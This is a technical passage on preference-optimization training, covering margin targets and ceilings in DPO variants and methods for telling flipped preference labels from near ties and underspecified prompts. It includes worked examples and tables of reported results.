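A training target is a margin that the loss pushes each pair to reach. Standard DPO has no explicit target, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that DPO approximates a ranking loss whose target for each pair is the reference model's likelihood margin. Pair 7's target is therefore −24, which also explains why DPO can reach a low loss on that pair without reversing the model's ranking. The paper proposes replacement losses whose targets cannot be negative.

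Other methods set a positive target. SimPO subtracts a fixed number $\gamma$ from its scaled per-token margin before applying the logistic function. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* compares three kinds of target: a fixed value of 1, a value based on the difference between the two responses' ratings, and a value inferred from judgements about which preferences are stronger.

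The per-token margin needed to reach a fixed target $\gamma$ depends on $\beta$, the constant that multiplies that margin. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO and lowered $\gamma$ from 6 to 1. The win rate rose from 3% to 49% on data with small gaps between responses, but stayed near 30% on data with large gaps. They concluded that the right target depends on the gaps in the dataset. However, $\beta$ was 2 for the small-gap data and 10 for the large-gap data, so a target of 6 corresponded to a per-token margin of 3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. This fivefold difference in $\beta$ may explain some of the difference in results.

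### ξ-DPO and its choice of quantile

ξ-DPO addresses the scale problem by taking its target from the distribution of margins before training. It first divides each per-token margin by the combined size of the two scores:

$$\rho = \frac{a_c - a_r}{|a_c + a_r|}$$

Here $a_c$ and $a_r$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and a constant factor such as $\beta$ cancels out. Pair 10 has averages of −0.8 and −3.2, so its ratio is 2.4/4.0 = 0.6.

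The target, $\xi$, is a percentile of these ratios under the initial policy (the model at the start of training). The loss is the squared distance between a pair's ratio and $\xi$, except that pairs already above $\xi$ have almost no effect. In the running example, the 95th percentile of the ratios is 0.46, so training would push up the ratio of every pair except pair 10.

The exception for pairs above the target is essential. Fan and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a baseline's, using a win rate that corrects for length. Removing the exception lowered one Llama-3-8B model's win rate from 57.5% to 21.7%, because the loss then pulled well-separated pairs back towards the target.

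They recommend the 95th percentile when a strong reward model ranked the responses, reasoning that such a model can distinguish responses of similar quality. They recommend the 99.9th percentile for datasets ranked by a weaker reward model. The table gives length-corrected win rates for one dataset of each kind.

| Percentile used for ξ | Llama-3-8B, stronger reward model | Mistral-7B, weaker reward model |
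|---|---|---|
| 90th | 56.4% | not tested |
| 92nd | 57.2% | not tested |
| 95th | 57.5% | 29.3% |
| 97th | not tested | 32.4% |
| 98th | not tested | 32.9% |
| 99.9th | 19.2% | 33.2% |

With the recommended percentiles, ξ-DPO scored two to three points above a tuned SimPO on these two datasets. Small changes to the percentile made little difference, but training with the 99.9th percentile on the Llama dataset failed badly, and the model produced repetitive text. The paper reports no results for percentiles below 90, so it provides no experimental evidence for Q80 as a target. Fan and colleagues argue that a lower percentile would exclude too many pairs from training. With Q80 as the target, a fifth of the pairs would start above it.

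Their measurements do not support their explanation for the two percentiles, which is that a weaker reward model produces datasets with more widely spread margins. The same Llama-3-8B model has a 95th-percentile ratio of 0.33 on the dataset from the weaker reward model and 0.35 on the dataset from the stronger one. The ratio is only 0.23 for Mistral, whose dataset also came from the weaker reward model. A developer therefore could not have chosen between the two percentiles from the margins alone.

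The 99.9th percentile also produces an extreme target for the Llama dataset from the weaker reward model. There $\xi$ is 0.90, which requires the rejected response's average log-probability to be 19 times as far below zero as the chosen one's. Few pairs could reach that ratio, so the target hardly limits training.

A percentile target does not protect training from flipped labels. With a target of 0.46, pair 1's ratio of −0.25 is 0.71 below the target, and pair 8's ratio of 0.20 is 0.26 below it. The loss pushes pair 1's ratio up nearly three times as hard as pair 8's, whether pair 1's label is right or wrong.

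### A separate target for each pair

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give every pair its own target, $\gamma_i$. Their method, γ-PO, uses the loss

$$-\log\sigma(m-\gamma_i),$$

where $m$ is the implicit reward margin of DPO or SimPO. It raises the target for pairs with large margins and lowers it for pairs with small ones, on the assumption that small margins indicate uncertain labels. A penalty keeps the targets from drifting too far from a uniform distribution. The targets depend on the current margins, so they change during training and do not come from a percentile of the initial distribution.

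The push on a pair is $\sigma(\gamma_i-m)$. Suppose the usual target is 1 and the method lowers it to 0.5. For a pair with a margin of 0, the push falls from 0.73 to 0.62. For a pair with a margin of −3, it falls only from 0.98 to 0.97. Lowering the target therefore weakens the push on near ties but barely changes it on pairs that the model ranks firmly against the label, which are more likely to be flips.

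Sun and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct with 10% and 20% of the labels flipped at random. The scores in the table are averages of two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and one from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts.

| Labels flipped | SimPO | SimPO with γ-PO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9 | 29.0 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 24.9 | 26.3 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 23.1 | 24.7 | 1.6 |

γ-PO did better at every noise level, and it also came out slightly ahead of two other methods for handling noisy pairs. But its advantage did not grow as the labels got worse. From no added flips to 20%, SimPO lost 3.8 points and γ-PO lost 4.3. The method seems to improve training in general, and these results do not show that it makes training less sensitive to flipped labels.

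### Ceilings on the margin

A ceiling stops a margin from growing further. Conflicting labels can create one without any change to the DPO loss. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a limit for a flip rate $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the logarithm is about 2.2, which is also the value at which conservative DPO stops increasing the margin. Dividing this value by $\beta$ converts it from the implicit reward scale to the log-probability scale.

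In the experiments, the margin reached 1,041 without label noise but only 114, 97 and 64 at flip rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The formula implies that the margin at 5% should be 2.1 times the margin at 20%, and the measured ratio was 1.8. The formula matches the absolute sizes only with an effective $\beta$ 4.4 times smaller than the nominal one. It therefore describes the trend reasonably well, but a developer would have to fit that factor before using the formula to predict a margin.

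Bounded Dynamic Margin DPO (BDM-DPO) builds a ceiling into the loss. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, designed it to reduce confident factual errors, which became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training in the five model families they examined. The ceiling falls as the reference model becomes less certain:

$$M_{\max}=3.8\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the reference model's predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over the possible tokens, and $|V|$ is the model's vocabulary size. A pair stops contributing to training once its implicit reward margin exceeds $M_{\max}$.

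If the reference model is certain, the ceiling is 3.8, or a probability of 0.98 for the recorded label. At maximum entropy, it is 1.4, or a probability of 0.80. Most predictions are far from that maximum, so uncertainty usually lowers the ceiling only moderately. For example, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an entropy of 2, the ceiling is about 3.1.

The comparison of BDM-DPO with standard DPO on Mistral-7B used 22,267 factual questions. A confident error is a wrong answer whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95.

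| Training epochs | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, BDM-DPO | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, BDM-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The benefit is small after one epoch because most margins have not yet reached the ceiling. It becomes substantial with longer training, but developers often stop DPO after one or a few epochs. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth under standard DPO, and the ceiling made little difference there.

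BDM-DPO sets its ceiling from the reference model's uncertainty, not from the distribution of margins, and it acts only on pairs whose margins already agree strongly with their labels. A flipped pair with a negative margin stays below the ceiling, so training still pushes the model toward the wrong label at full strength. The method may keep the model from becoming too confident in a wrong label it has already learned, but it does not prevent the model from learning that label.

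### Deciding what counts as near zero

An analyst looking for near ties could flag every pair whose margin is at most a quarter of Q80 in absolute value. For the ten pairs, that limit is 0.165, which flags pairs 4, 5 and 6. A quarter of the 70th percentile would flag only pair 5, a quarter of the 90th would flag pairs 3 to 6, and half of Q80 would flag pairs 3 to 7. Neither the percentile nor the fraction has a theoretical basis, so an analyst should check how the list changes with each before drawing conclusions from it.

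*Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) instead keeps pairs whose per-token margins under a reference model exceed a fixed threshold in absolute value. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, higher thresholds selected pairs with clearer preferences. A threshold of 0.2 would keep seven of the ten running pairs, including the first three, whose margins are negative. Because the rule doesn't depend on the margin's sign, it can keep a pair with a flipped label as easily as one with a correct label.

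Percentile rules adapt to the scale of the margins but always select a fixed share of the data. *P²-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucinations, started with 5,733 pairs and kept those in the central 95% of reference-model margins. The stated reason was that very large positive and very negative margins are less useful for training. This rule would remove pairs 1 and 10 from the ten pairs, and it would remove about 5% of a large dataset even if every label were correct. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) allows either a percentile rank or a fixed threshold, but it uses DPO's implicit reward gap instead of a base model's margin.

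Measurement error is a better-founded reference. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Quantization slightly changes a reward model's margin $m$, and the ranking reverses if the change is larger than the original margin and in the opposite direction. The paper models the error as normal with standard deviation $\sigma_q$, so the probability of a reversal is $\Phi(-z)$, where $z=|m|/\sigma_q$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

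This formula gives a 50% chance of reversal at a margin of 0, 16% at one standard deviation and 2% at two. After the researchers rescaled the margins, results from six reward models, each with 6,765 comparisons, lay close to the same curve. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89% to 100% of the reversals occurred within two standard deviations of zero. The error scale can therefore be used to compare models and to define which margins are near zero.

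An analyst could estimate a similar scale for a base model by scoring each pair under several reasonable prompt formats. If a margin is smaller than the usual variation between formats, there is little reason to trust its sign. But this test only measures how stable the score is, and a stable score can still fail to reflect what people prefer.

A small margin alone is not a reason to drop a pair, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues that close comparisons can help training.

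### Comparing Q80 with the 20th percentile

By definition, 80% of the margins in any dataset lie below Q80, apart from ties and rounding, so this share doesn't measure how many pairs are ambiguous. It is the same for a dataset of easy, correctly labelled comparisons as for one with random labels.

Q80 can also be positive when the model ranks responses no better than chance. If the margins follow a normal distribution centred on zero, half of them are positive and Q80 is 0.84 standard deviations above zero. The 20th percentile, or Q20, is then 0.84 standard deviations below zero. This symmetry is visible only when Q80 is compared with Q20.

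| Margins | Q20 | Q80 | Q20/Q80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 1, no flips | 0.16 | 1.84 | 0.09 |
| The same margins with 20% flips | −0.45 | 1.68 | −0.27 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | −0.84 | 0.84 | −1.00 |
| The ten pairs | −0.26 | 0.66 | −0.39 |

The flips move Q20 by 0.61 but Q80 by only 0.16, so Q80 is the better unit and Q20 is more useful for detecting the flips. The midpoint between them also reflects much of the change that Q80 barely shows. In the normal example, the midpoint falls from 1.00 to 0.61, almost exactly as far as the mean, but a few extreme margins have little effect on it. For the ten pairs, it is 0.20 whether pair 10's margin is 2.4 or 24.

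Nearly symmetric margins occur in practice. The median ratio was 0.00 in all four datasets that Fan and colleagues used. For the Llama dataset from the weaker reward model, the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles were −0.19, −0.08, 0.10 and 0.22. Q80 would be between 0.10 and 0.22, although the model favoured the chosen response only about half the time. The instruction-tuned models were scoring responses sampled from the same model, so neither response had an obvious advantage in likelihood.

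Margins from separately written responses can also be close to balanced around zero. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) computed total likelihood margins for the UltraFeedback training set with three versions of Llama-3-8B, ranging from the pretrained model to a preference-trained one. Even with the preference-trained version, about 45% of the margins were negative. If those margins were normally distributed, Q80 would be 0.97 standard deviations and Q20 would be −0.72, giving a Q20/Q80 ratio of −0.74. The study did not correct for length, which may account for some of the negative margins.

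Like the histogram, the ratio cannot separate flipped labels from the model's own mistakes. The ten pairs have a ratio of −0.39, which could come from a clean dataset scored by a mediocre model or a noisy one scored by a better model.

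## Telling a flipped label from an underspecified prompt

An analyst cannot tell from the margin and label alone why a pair looks suspicious. Pair 5 in the running example, with a margin of 0.0, may be a near tie, have an underspecified prompt or require knowledge the base model lacks. Pair 1, with a margin of −1.2, may have a flipped label, or its label may be correct and the negative margin a result of the model's biases. Choosing between these explanations requires information from outside the pair.

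Other scores that summarise a model's uncertainty in one number have the same weakness. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable answers, so a model that splits its probability between them may have learned both. The paper tests how well six uncertainty scores from Llama-3.1-8B identify ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, a dataset of questions with annotated alternative answers, every score had an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55, barely better than guessing. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.73 there, but no more than 0.60 on two other datasets. The six scores describe answers the model generates, whereas a margin compares two given responses. But a margin also reduces the output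 probabilities to one number, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

### What one label per pair can reveal

A single label is little evidence of whether it was flipped, even under ideal conditions. If half the labels are flipped, the best test, which uses the true reward difference $d$, makes an expected $n/(1+e^{|d|})$ mistakes on $n$ pairs with the same $|d|$. With 1,000 pairs and $|d| = 3$, that is about 47 mistakes. Getting below one expected mistake requires $|d|$ to be about $\log n$ or more, which is 6.9 for 1,000 pairs and 11.5 for 100,000.

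Luo and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If every pair satisfies

$$|d| \ge (1+\delta)\log n$$

for some fixed $\delta > 0$, the best test identifies every flip with a probability that tends to 1 as the dataset grows, because the expected number of mistakes is below $n \cdot n^{-(1+\delta)} = n^{-\delta}$. If a fixed share of the pairs has reward differences below some constant, the probability of identifying every flip tends to 0 for any method. Real datasets are in the second situation. A difference of 6.9 means that only about one rater in 1,000 would prefer the worse response, and few comparisons between two competent answers are that lopsided.

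The theorem assumes that labels are independent, that the analyst knows each reward difference exactly, and that each label either records the rater's preference or reverses it. The negative half also assumes that flips are as common as correct labels. A lower flip rate means fewer mistakes, but it doesn't make the flips easier to find. When $d$ is 0 and 10% of labels are flips, the best strategy is to call every label correct, which misses every flip. The theorem also doesn't cover underspecified prompts, since it gives each pair a single reward difference. It concerns finding every flip, which is much harder than finding most of them.

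Their training method, RW-DPO, is designed to find the detectable flips. It begins with an ordinary DPO fit and gives every pair a reliability weight of 1. It then divides the margins by a robust measure of their spread, lowers the weight of pairs whose scaled margins go against their labels by more than a set amount, and trains again with the new weights. If a pair's margin stays strongly against its label, its weight can reach 0, and training then uses the reversed label. Luo and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the detectable flips in a simplified setting, where the reward is a linear function of a fixed number of features and reward differences grow faster than $\log n$. The proof also requires the first fit to point in roughly the right direction. Flips that follow a feature can break that condition. For example, if many careless raters choose the longer response, the first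 fit may learn to reward length, and the method would then lower the weight of correct labels that favor shorter responses.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on a language model trained on UltraFeedback with randomly flipped labels. In one simulated case, flips occurred only where the reward difference was at least 3.5.

| | Simulation, clear-cut flips | Qwen2.5-1.5B, random flips |
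|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 5% and 10% | 10% to 30% |
| Flips that the method flagged | 95% | 30–31% |
| Correct labels that it flagged | 0.8% | 11–13% |
| Flags that were flips | 91% | 24–50% |

The method works very well when it has the right model of the data and the flips are blatant. On the language model, at least half of the method's flags were wrong, although random flags would have been right only 10% to 30% of the time. Some of the random flips were in close comparisons, which no method could have resolved.

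RW-DPO still produced good models, averaging a 54% win rate against DPO trained on clean labels across the three flip rates, while ordinary DPO averaged 41%. Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, also averaged 54%, yet its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would. A method can therefore improve training on noisy labels without identifying which labels are wrong.

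### Too few linked comparisons

Several comparisons on the same prompt could in principle separate noise from closeness. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own noise scale $q$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{q}\right)$$

Choices alone determine only the ratio of the reward difference to $q$. For example, a difference of 1 with $q = 1$ and a difference of 3 with $q = 3$ both give a probability of 0.73. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish an unclear prompt, which might have a large $q$, from a near tie, which might have a small reward difference.

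Recorded preference strengths can sometimes break this deadlock. In the version of their method, UNM-DPO, that has this property, each recorded strength $k$ acts as a known threshold, and a comparison has the score

$$t = \frac{r_A - r_B - k}{q}.$$

Suppose raters compare three responses to one prompt and prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, each with strength 1. The reward differences cancel around the loop, since $(r_a - r_b) + (r_b - r_c) - (r_a - r_c) = 0$. Adding the scores with the same signs therefore gives $-(1+1-1)/q = -1/q$, which determines $q$. If the preference for a over c had strength 2, the strengths would also cancel and $q$ would remain unknown. Khorasani and colleagues prove more generally that the scores determine $q$ unless each response can be assigned a number so that every recorded strength equals the difference between the two responses' numbers.

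They then counted how many prompts in two public datasets meet this condition, after removing ties.

| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 6,765 | 22,756 |
| Prompts with more than one distinct pair | 1 | 644 |
| Prompts that meet the condition | 0 | 12 |

Eleven of the 12 prompts have the same pair recorded with different strengths, and only one has a loop of linked comparisons. Even for these 12, the theorem assumes the scores $t$ are known, but the data contain only the raters' choices and strengths. The two datasets therefore provide almost no information for estimating a separate noise level for each prompt.

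UNM-DPO avoids this by training a small network to predict $q$ from features of the prompt, pooling evidence across the dataset. This seems to help training. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best version won 57.7% of 800 comparisons against a copy with $q$ fixed at 1. But Khorasani and colleagues warn that the predicted scale may mix annotation uncertainty, task difficulty and unclear prompts with errors in the auxiliary models that supply the margins. They also prove that more variable response lengths alone can raise a prompt's scale when the margins are not normalised for length. A high predicted $q$ is therefore a reason to read a prompt, but doesn't show that the prompt is underspecified.

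### Four further checks

If the cause is unclear from the existing data, an analyst has to collect more. The table lists four checks, from cheapest to most expensive, and the result to expect for each cause. Real pairs often won't match these results exactly, especially when two causes occur together.

| Check | Flipped label | Near tie | Underspecified prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the judgement | Repeats mostly contradict the label | Repeats vary or come out as ties | Repeats vary, or stay the same if the judge keeps to one reading |
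| Write each reading into the prompt | Margin stays negative | Margin stays near zero | Margin changes sign between readings |
| Compare several models | Most margins are clearly negative | Margins are small, with mixed signs | Margins are small, or large with opposite signs |
| Ask several raters | Most choose the rejected response | Votes split, with weak preferences | Votes split, with strong preferences on both sides |

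### Repeating the judgement

Scoring a pair twice with the same base model and prompt gives almost the same margin, so the repeated judgement has to come from the original rater or, more cheaply, from a language model acting as judge. The language model's judgement is a true repeat only if the same model supplied the original label, and is a second opinion if a person did.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured how often a judge changes its verdict when nothing else changes. GPT-4.1 compared fixed answers from two models to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult coding and mathematics questions. It judged each pair in both orders on a scale from −2 to 2, and Yorke averaged the verdicts. Rerunning the same setup at temperature zero moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts.

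The change rate depended heavily on the margin, which here means the size of the averaged verdict. Yorke took the margin from a separate third run.

| Verdict margin | Outcomes that changed on a rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

Most changes were into or out of a tie, and the winner reversed on only 2.0% of prompts. So if several reruns all contradict a label from such a judge, the label is unlikely to be an ordinary fluctuation. A verdict that keeps changing is harder to interpret because, as Yorke points out, an ambiguous prompt and an unstable judge would produce the same pattern.

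Verdicts can also be stable but wrong. When the judge had to return only a label, without reasoning first, reruns changed just 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes. But those outcomes differed from the default setup's on 38% to 47% of prompts, mostly because the judge returned more ties in the label-only setup. At least one of the two setups must therefore often be wrong.

The study has almost no human labels, so its rates do not carry over to people. It also compared two models of nearly equal strength, which produces many close calls. The link between closeness and instability probably does carry over. In *CLARIFY* (2025), people compared clips of simulated robot tasks whose true scores the researchers knew. The larger the difference in score, the more often people gave a clear preference and the more accurate they were. When people judge the same pair again, they may remember their first answer and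 repeat it for consistency, a problem that model reruns don't have.

### Writing each reading into the prompt

A more direct test for underspecification is to add a sentence to the prompt that fixes one reading, recompute the margin, then do the same for the other reading. The HelpSteer2 prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" illustrates the test, with invented margins. Suppose the chosen response prints a database command prompt and the rejected response describes the server's design.

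| Prompt | Margin (invented) |
|---|---|
| As written | 0.05 |
| Adding "Reply only with what the terminal would display." | +1.5 |
| Adding "Introduce yourself and explain how you work." | −1.4 |

Each reading of the prompt has a clear winner, even though the margin of 0.05 suggests a near tie. The label is right if the user wanted a simulated terminal and wrong if they wanted an explanation. All three margins would be small if the responses were nearly tied, and probably negative, say −1.2, −1.3 and −1.0, if the label were flipped. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge would also give three small margins, so this check cannot distinguish that case from a near tie.

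Pitis and colleagues show that if a prompt's reward is the average over what users might mean, the reward difference for the prompt as written is the average of the differences under each reading. With equal weights, the difference is $0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times (-1.4) = 0.05$. If 90% of users had the terminal in mind, it would be 1.21. An underspecified prompt can therefore have a large margin when one reading dominates, and a search confined to small margins would miss it. A base model's log-probabilities don't average exactly like this, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

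The check works only if the model responds to the added sentence. Pitis and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs of examples from their dataset of preferences that reverse when the context changes. Human checkers agreed with 97% of the labels in a sample of 100 when the context was a one-sentence criterion.

| Model | Correct without context | Correct with a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 52% | 68% |
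| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B, pretrained | 50% | 73% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 52% | 93% |

Without the context, all four models performed at chance, as the design required. The pretrained models gained much less from it than the instruction-tuned ones, and sometimes ignored it. When Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings, agreement with the original labels should have dropped below 50%. The pretrained 8B model still agreed with 58% of labels on one dataset and 78% on another. These models rated responses through a judging prompt, and likelihood margins may respond differently to context. Models released since 2024 may also follow added context better.

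A margin that doesn't change is therefore weak evidence that the prompt is clear, at least with a pretrained model. A change of sign is stronger evidence that it is underspecified, though the added sentence may raise a response's probability just because the two share words. An analyst can test for that by rewording the sentence, and can add an irrelevant sentence to see how much the margin moves when the addition shouldn't matter.

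Analysts should write the readings before they see the label. On 1,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 write a likely context for each prompt. Their 7B reward model agreed with 77% of the votes when it had no context. Agreement was 78% with contexts that GPT-4 wrote without seeing the vote, and 91% with contexts it wrote after seeing the vote. An analyst who knows the label can usually invent a reading that justifies it, and would then mistake flipped labels for underspecified prompts. Some of the contexts written after seeing the vote may still describe what the user really wanted.

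### Ambiguity from a model's label probabilities

Writing readings for every prompt takes time, so a way to detect underspecification from probabilities alone would be convenient. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) proposes such a measure for tasks where a model labels inputs by following written instructions. A label counts as admissible for an input if the model gives it at least a threshold probability, such as 0.2. Ambiguity is then measured as the share of inputs with two or more admissible labels.

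This share limits how accurate a learner can be. Suppose two readings of a moderation rule disagree about 30% of comments, and the training labels never reveal which reading applies. Any prediction about one of those comments is wrong under one of the readings, so the learner's error rate is at least 15% under the reading it fits worse. More labels from the same source would not lower this minimum, so the analyst has to clarify the rule or find a source that reveals the intended reading.

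Anahtarci tested the measure with Qwen 2.5–3B on 100 borderline comments. Under one wording of the moderation task, both labels were admissible for 29% of comments. Subtracting 12 points for sampling error and halving the remainder gives a guaranteed minimum error of 8.4%. Two control tasks with exact rules gave zero, as they should. But a paraphrase of the moderation task also gave zero, because the model put nearly all its probability on one label.

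The measure also does not distinguish between the causes of a small margin. With two labels, both pass a threshold of 0.2 when the log of their probability ratio is between −1.39 and 1.39. If the labels were "A is better" and "B is better" for a preference pair, the measure would group together near ties, ambiguous prompts and gaps in the model's knowledge.

To test whether the overlap corresponded to readings a person could write down, Anahtarci wrote one policy that removes only explicit threats, slurs and targeted abuse, and another that also removes veiled harassment. The two policies gave different labels to 76% of new comments, so the task clearly allowed both. However, the narrow policy's label was not admissible under the original wording for 24% of comments, and the broad policy's label was not admissible for 36%. The guarantee therefore does not carry over from the model's probabilities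 to these readings.

The connection to human labels is weaker still. Anahtarci applied the same formula to ChaosNLI, in which about 100 people labelled each pair of sentences, using the share of people who chose a label in place of the model's probability. At least two labels each reached 20% on about 52% of the items from one source and 75% from another. The formula works on human votes, but the calculation involved no model, so it does not show that the measure computed from a model's probabilities would pick out the items that divide people. With the 20% cutoff, the sentence about advances in electronics that divided annotators 82 to 17 to 1 would count as unambiguous.

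### Comparing several models

A second model can help show whether a margin reflects the first model's limitations. If a small model's margin is near zero and a larger model from the same family clearly favours one response, the small model probably lacked the knowledge to judge. Dividing each margin by its model's Q80 makes the two comparable, because raw scales differ.

Several models that contradict a label are stronger evidence of a flip only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that 10% of labels are flips and each model ranks 73% of correctly labelled pairs as the label does. A negative margin from one model then means a 23% chance of a flip. If three models make independent errors, negative margins from all three raise the chance to

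$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.73^3}{0.1 \times 0.73^3 + 0.9 \times 0.27^3} = 69\%.$$

If the models all make the same errors, the figure stays at 23%. Language models share much of their training text and a bias toward familiar phrasing, so the true figure lies in between. Models from different developers are a better choice than three sizes of one model.

Disagreement between models is also hard to interpret. In an earlier part of Yorke's study, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same answers under the same instructions. Agreement between different models (weighted kappa) was 0.44 to 0.55, compared with 0.76 between reruns of GPT-4.1. The models therefore differed by more than run-to-run noise, perhaps because they read some prompts differently, but also because they have different standards and abilities. Adding each reading to the prompt and scoring the result with every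 model would help separate these causes. If the models disagree about the prompt as written but agree once the reading is fixed, the prompt is the likely cause.

### Asking several raters

Asking new raters is the most expensive check, but it is the only one that measures human preferences directly. It works very well when one response is better under every reading of the prompt. For a reward difference of 3, one rater prefers the worse response 4.7% of the time, while a majority of five independent raters does so 0.1% of the time.

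More votes do not help in the same way with an underspecified prompt. If the invented margins for the PostgreSQL prompt were reward differences and half the raters read the prompt each way, 82% of one group and 20% of the other would choose the simulated terminal. The overall share would be 51%, as it would be for a near tie, so the share alone could not distinguish the two cases. The 60:40 split has the same problem because it also has several possible causes.

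Recorded preference strengths add some information. Khorasani and colleagues examined 7,165 votes in HelpSteer3 where the pair's other raters all agreed on the better response. When the others' preferences were weak, the remaining rater agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When they were stronger, the remaining rater agreed in all 3,929 cases, which suggests that filtering before the data's release may have removed some dissenting votes. The analysis also leaves out pairs on which the other raters disagreed, where underspecified prompts are most likely. It therefore supports using strength to recognise near ties more than to recognise ambiguity.

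Raters can also explain how they understood the prompt, which an analyst can't learn from a base model's margin. Asking "What did you think the user wanted?" takes little extra time when a rater is already reading the pair. For a more rigorous test, an analyst can show one group of raters the prompt with the first reading added and another group the prompt with the second. If the two groups clearly prefer different responses, the prompt was underspecified. If both groups still split evenly, the pair is probably a near tie or a matter of taste. If both reject the chosen response, the original label was probably flipped.

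## Testing whether the flags are right

In a large dataset, having several raters check every suspicious pair would cost too much, so an analyst needs to know how far to trust a detector's flags. A detector here is any rule that turns scores into flags, such as flagging every pair with a negative margin. Its precision is the share of flagged labels that are flips, and its recall is the share of flips it flags.

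Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and 10% of the labels are flipped. A detector catches 70% of the flipped labels and also flags 15% of the correct ones.

| | Flips | Sound labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 | 1,350 | 2,050 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 7,650 | 7,950 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The precision is 700/2,050, or 34%. The detector is almost five times as likely to flag a flip as a sound label, but sound labels are nine times as common, so about two flags in three are wrong. Reviewing the flagged pairs is still worthwhile, because a random sample would contain only 10% flips. Reversing every flagged label would correct 700 labels and spoil 1,350, raising the flip rate from 10% to 16.5%. Precision also depends on the flip rate. The same detector would have a precision of 9% if 2% of the labels were flips and 67% if 30% were.

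An analyst can estimate the flags' precision and recall by deliberately flipping some labels and checking whether those pairs are flagged, by having people relabel a blind sample of flagged and unflagged pairs, or by comparing the flags with a small set of trusted labels. Reading a few striking cases, such as the two that Cao and colleagues published, does not measure precision or recall.

### Injecting known flips

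An analyst injects flips by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in randomly selected pairs, then records the swaps and runs the detector. Cho and colleagues swap each pair independently with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%, and use the same random seed for every method so that the errors are identical. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also uses one fixed set of swaps for all methods.

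The dataset usually contains flips already, which distorts the result. Suppose the analyst swaps 1,000 labels, 10% of the dataset above. This makes 900 sound labels wrong and 100 wrong labels right, so there are now 1,800 wrong labels. If the detector still catches 70% of wrong labels and flags 15% of sound ones, it raises 2,490 flags. Of these, 1,260 are right, so its precision is 51%. But the analyst has a record of only the swaps and therefore counts 645 flags as right, for an apparent precision of 26%. Neither figure matches the 34% precision on the original data. Recall is distorted less, with an apparent value of 65% against a true value of 70%. Injecting flips into pairs with trusted labels avoids the problem.

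Testing the flags by injecting label flips needs no new computation if the base model is fixed. Swapping two responses only changes the sign of the margin, so a rule that flags negative margins catches an injected flip exactly when the original margin was positive. In the running example, five of the ten margins are positive and four are negative. If all ten original labels are right, the rule would catch 50% of random flips and wrongly flag 40% of the unflipped labels. At a flip rate of 10%, its precision would be 12%. Here the test measures only how often the model agrees with the labels. Injection is more informative for methods that train on the suspect labels, such as RW-DPO, because they may memorise some of the flips.

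### Why injected flips are easier to find than real ones

Randomly injected flips fall evenly on easy and hard comparisons, whereas people make more mistakes when two responses are close. Those mistakes are harder to find, because flipping the label on a close pair changes its margin only slightly.

The table uses the earlier example of normally distributed margins with 20% of labels flipped, either at random or concentrated on pairs whose margins would otherwise lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

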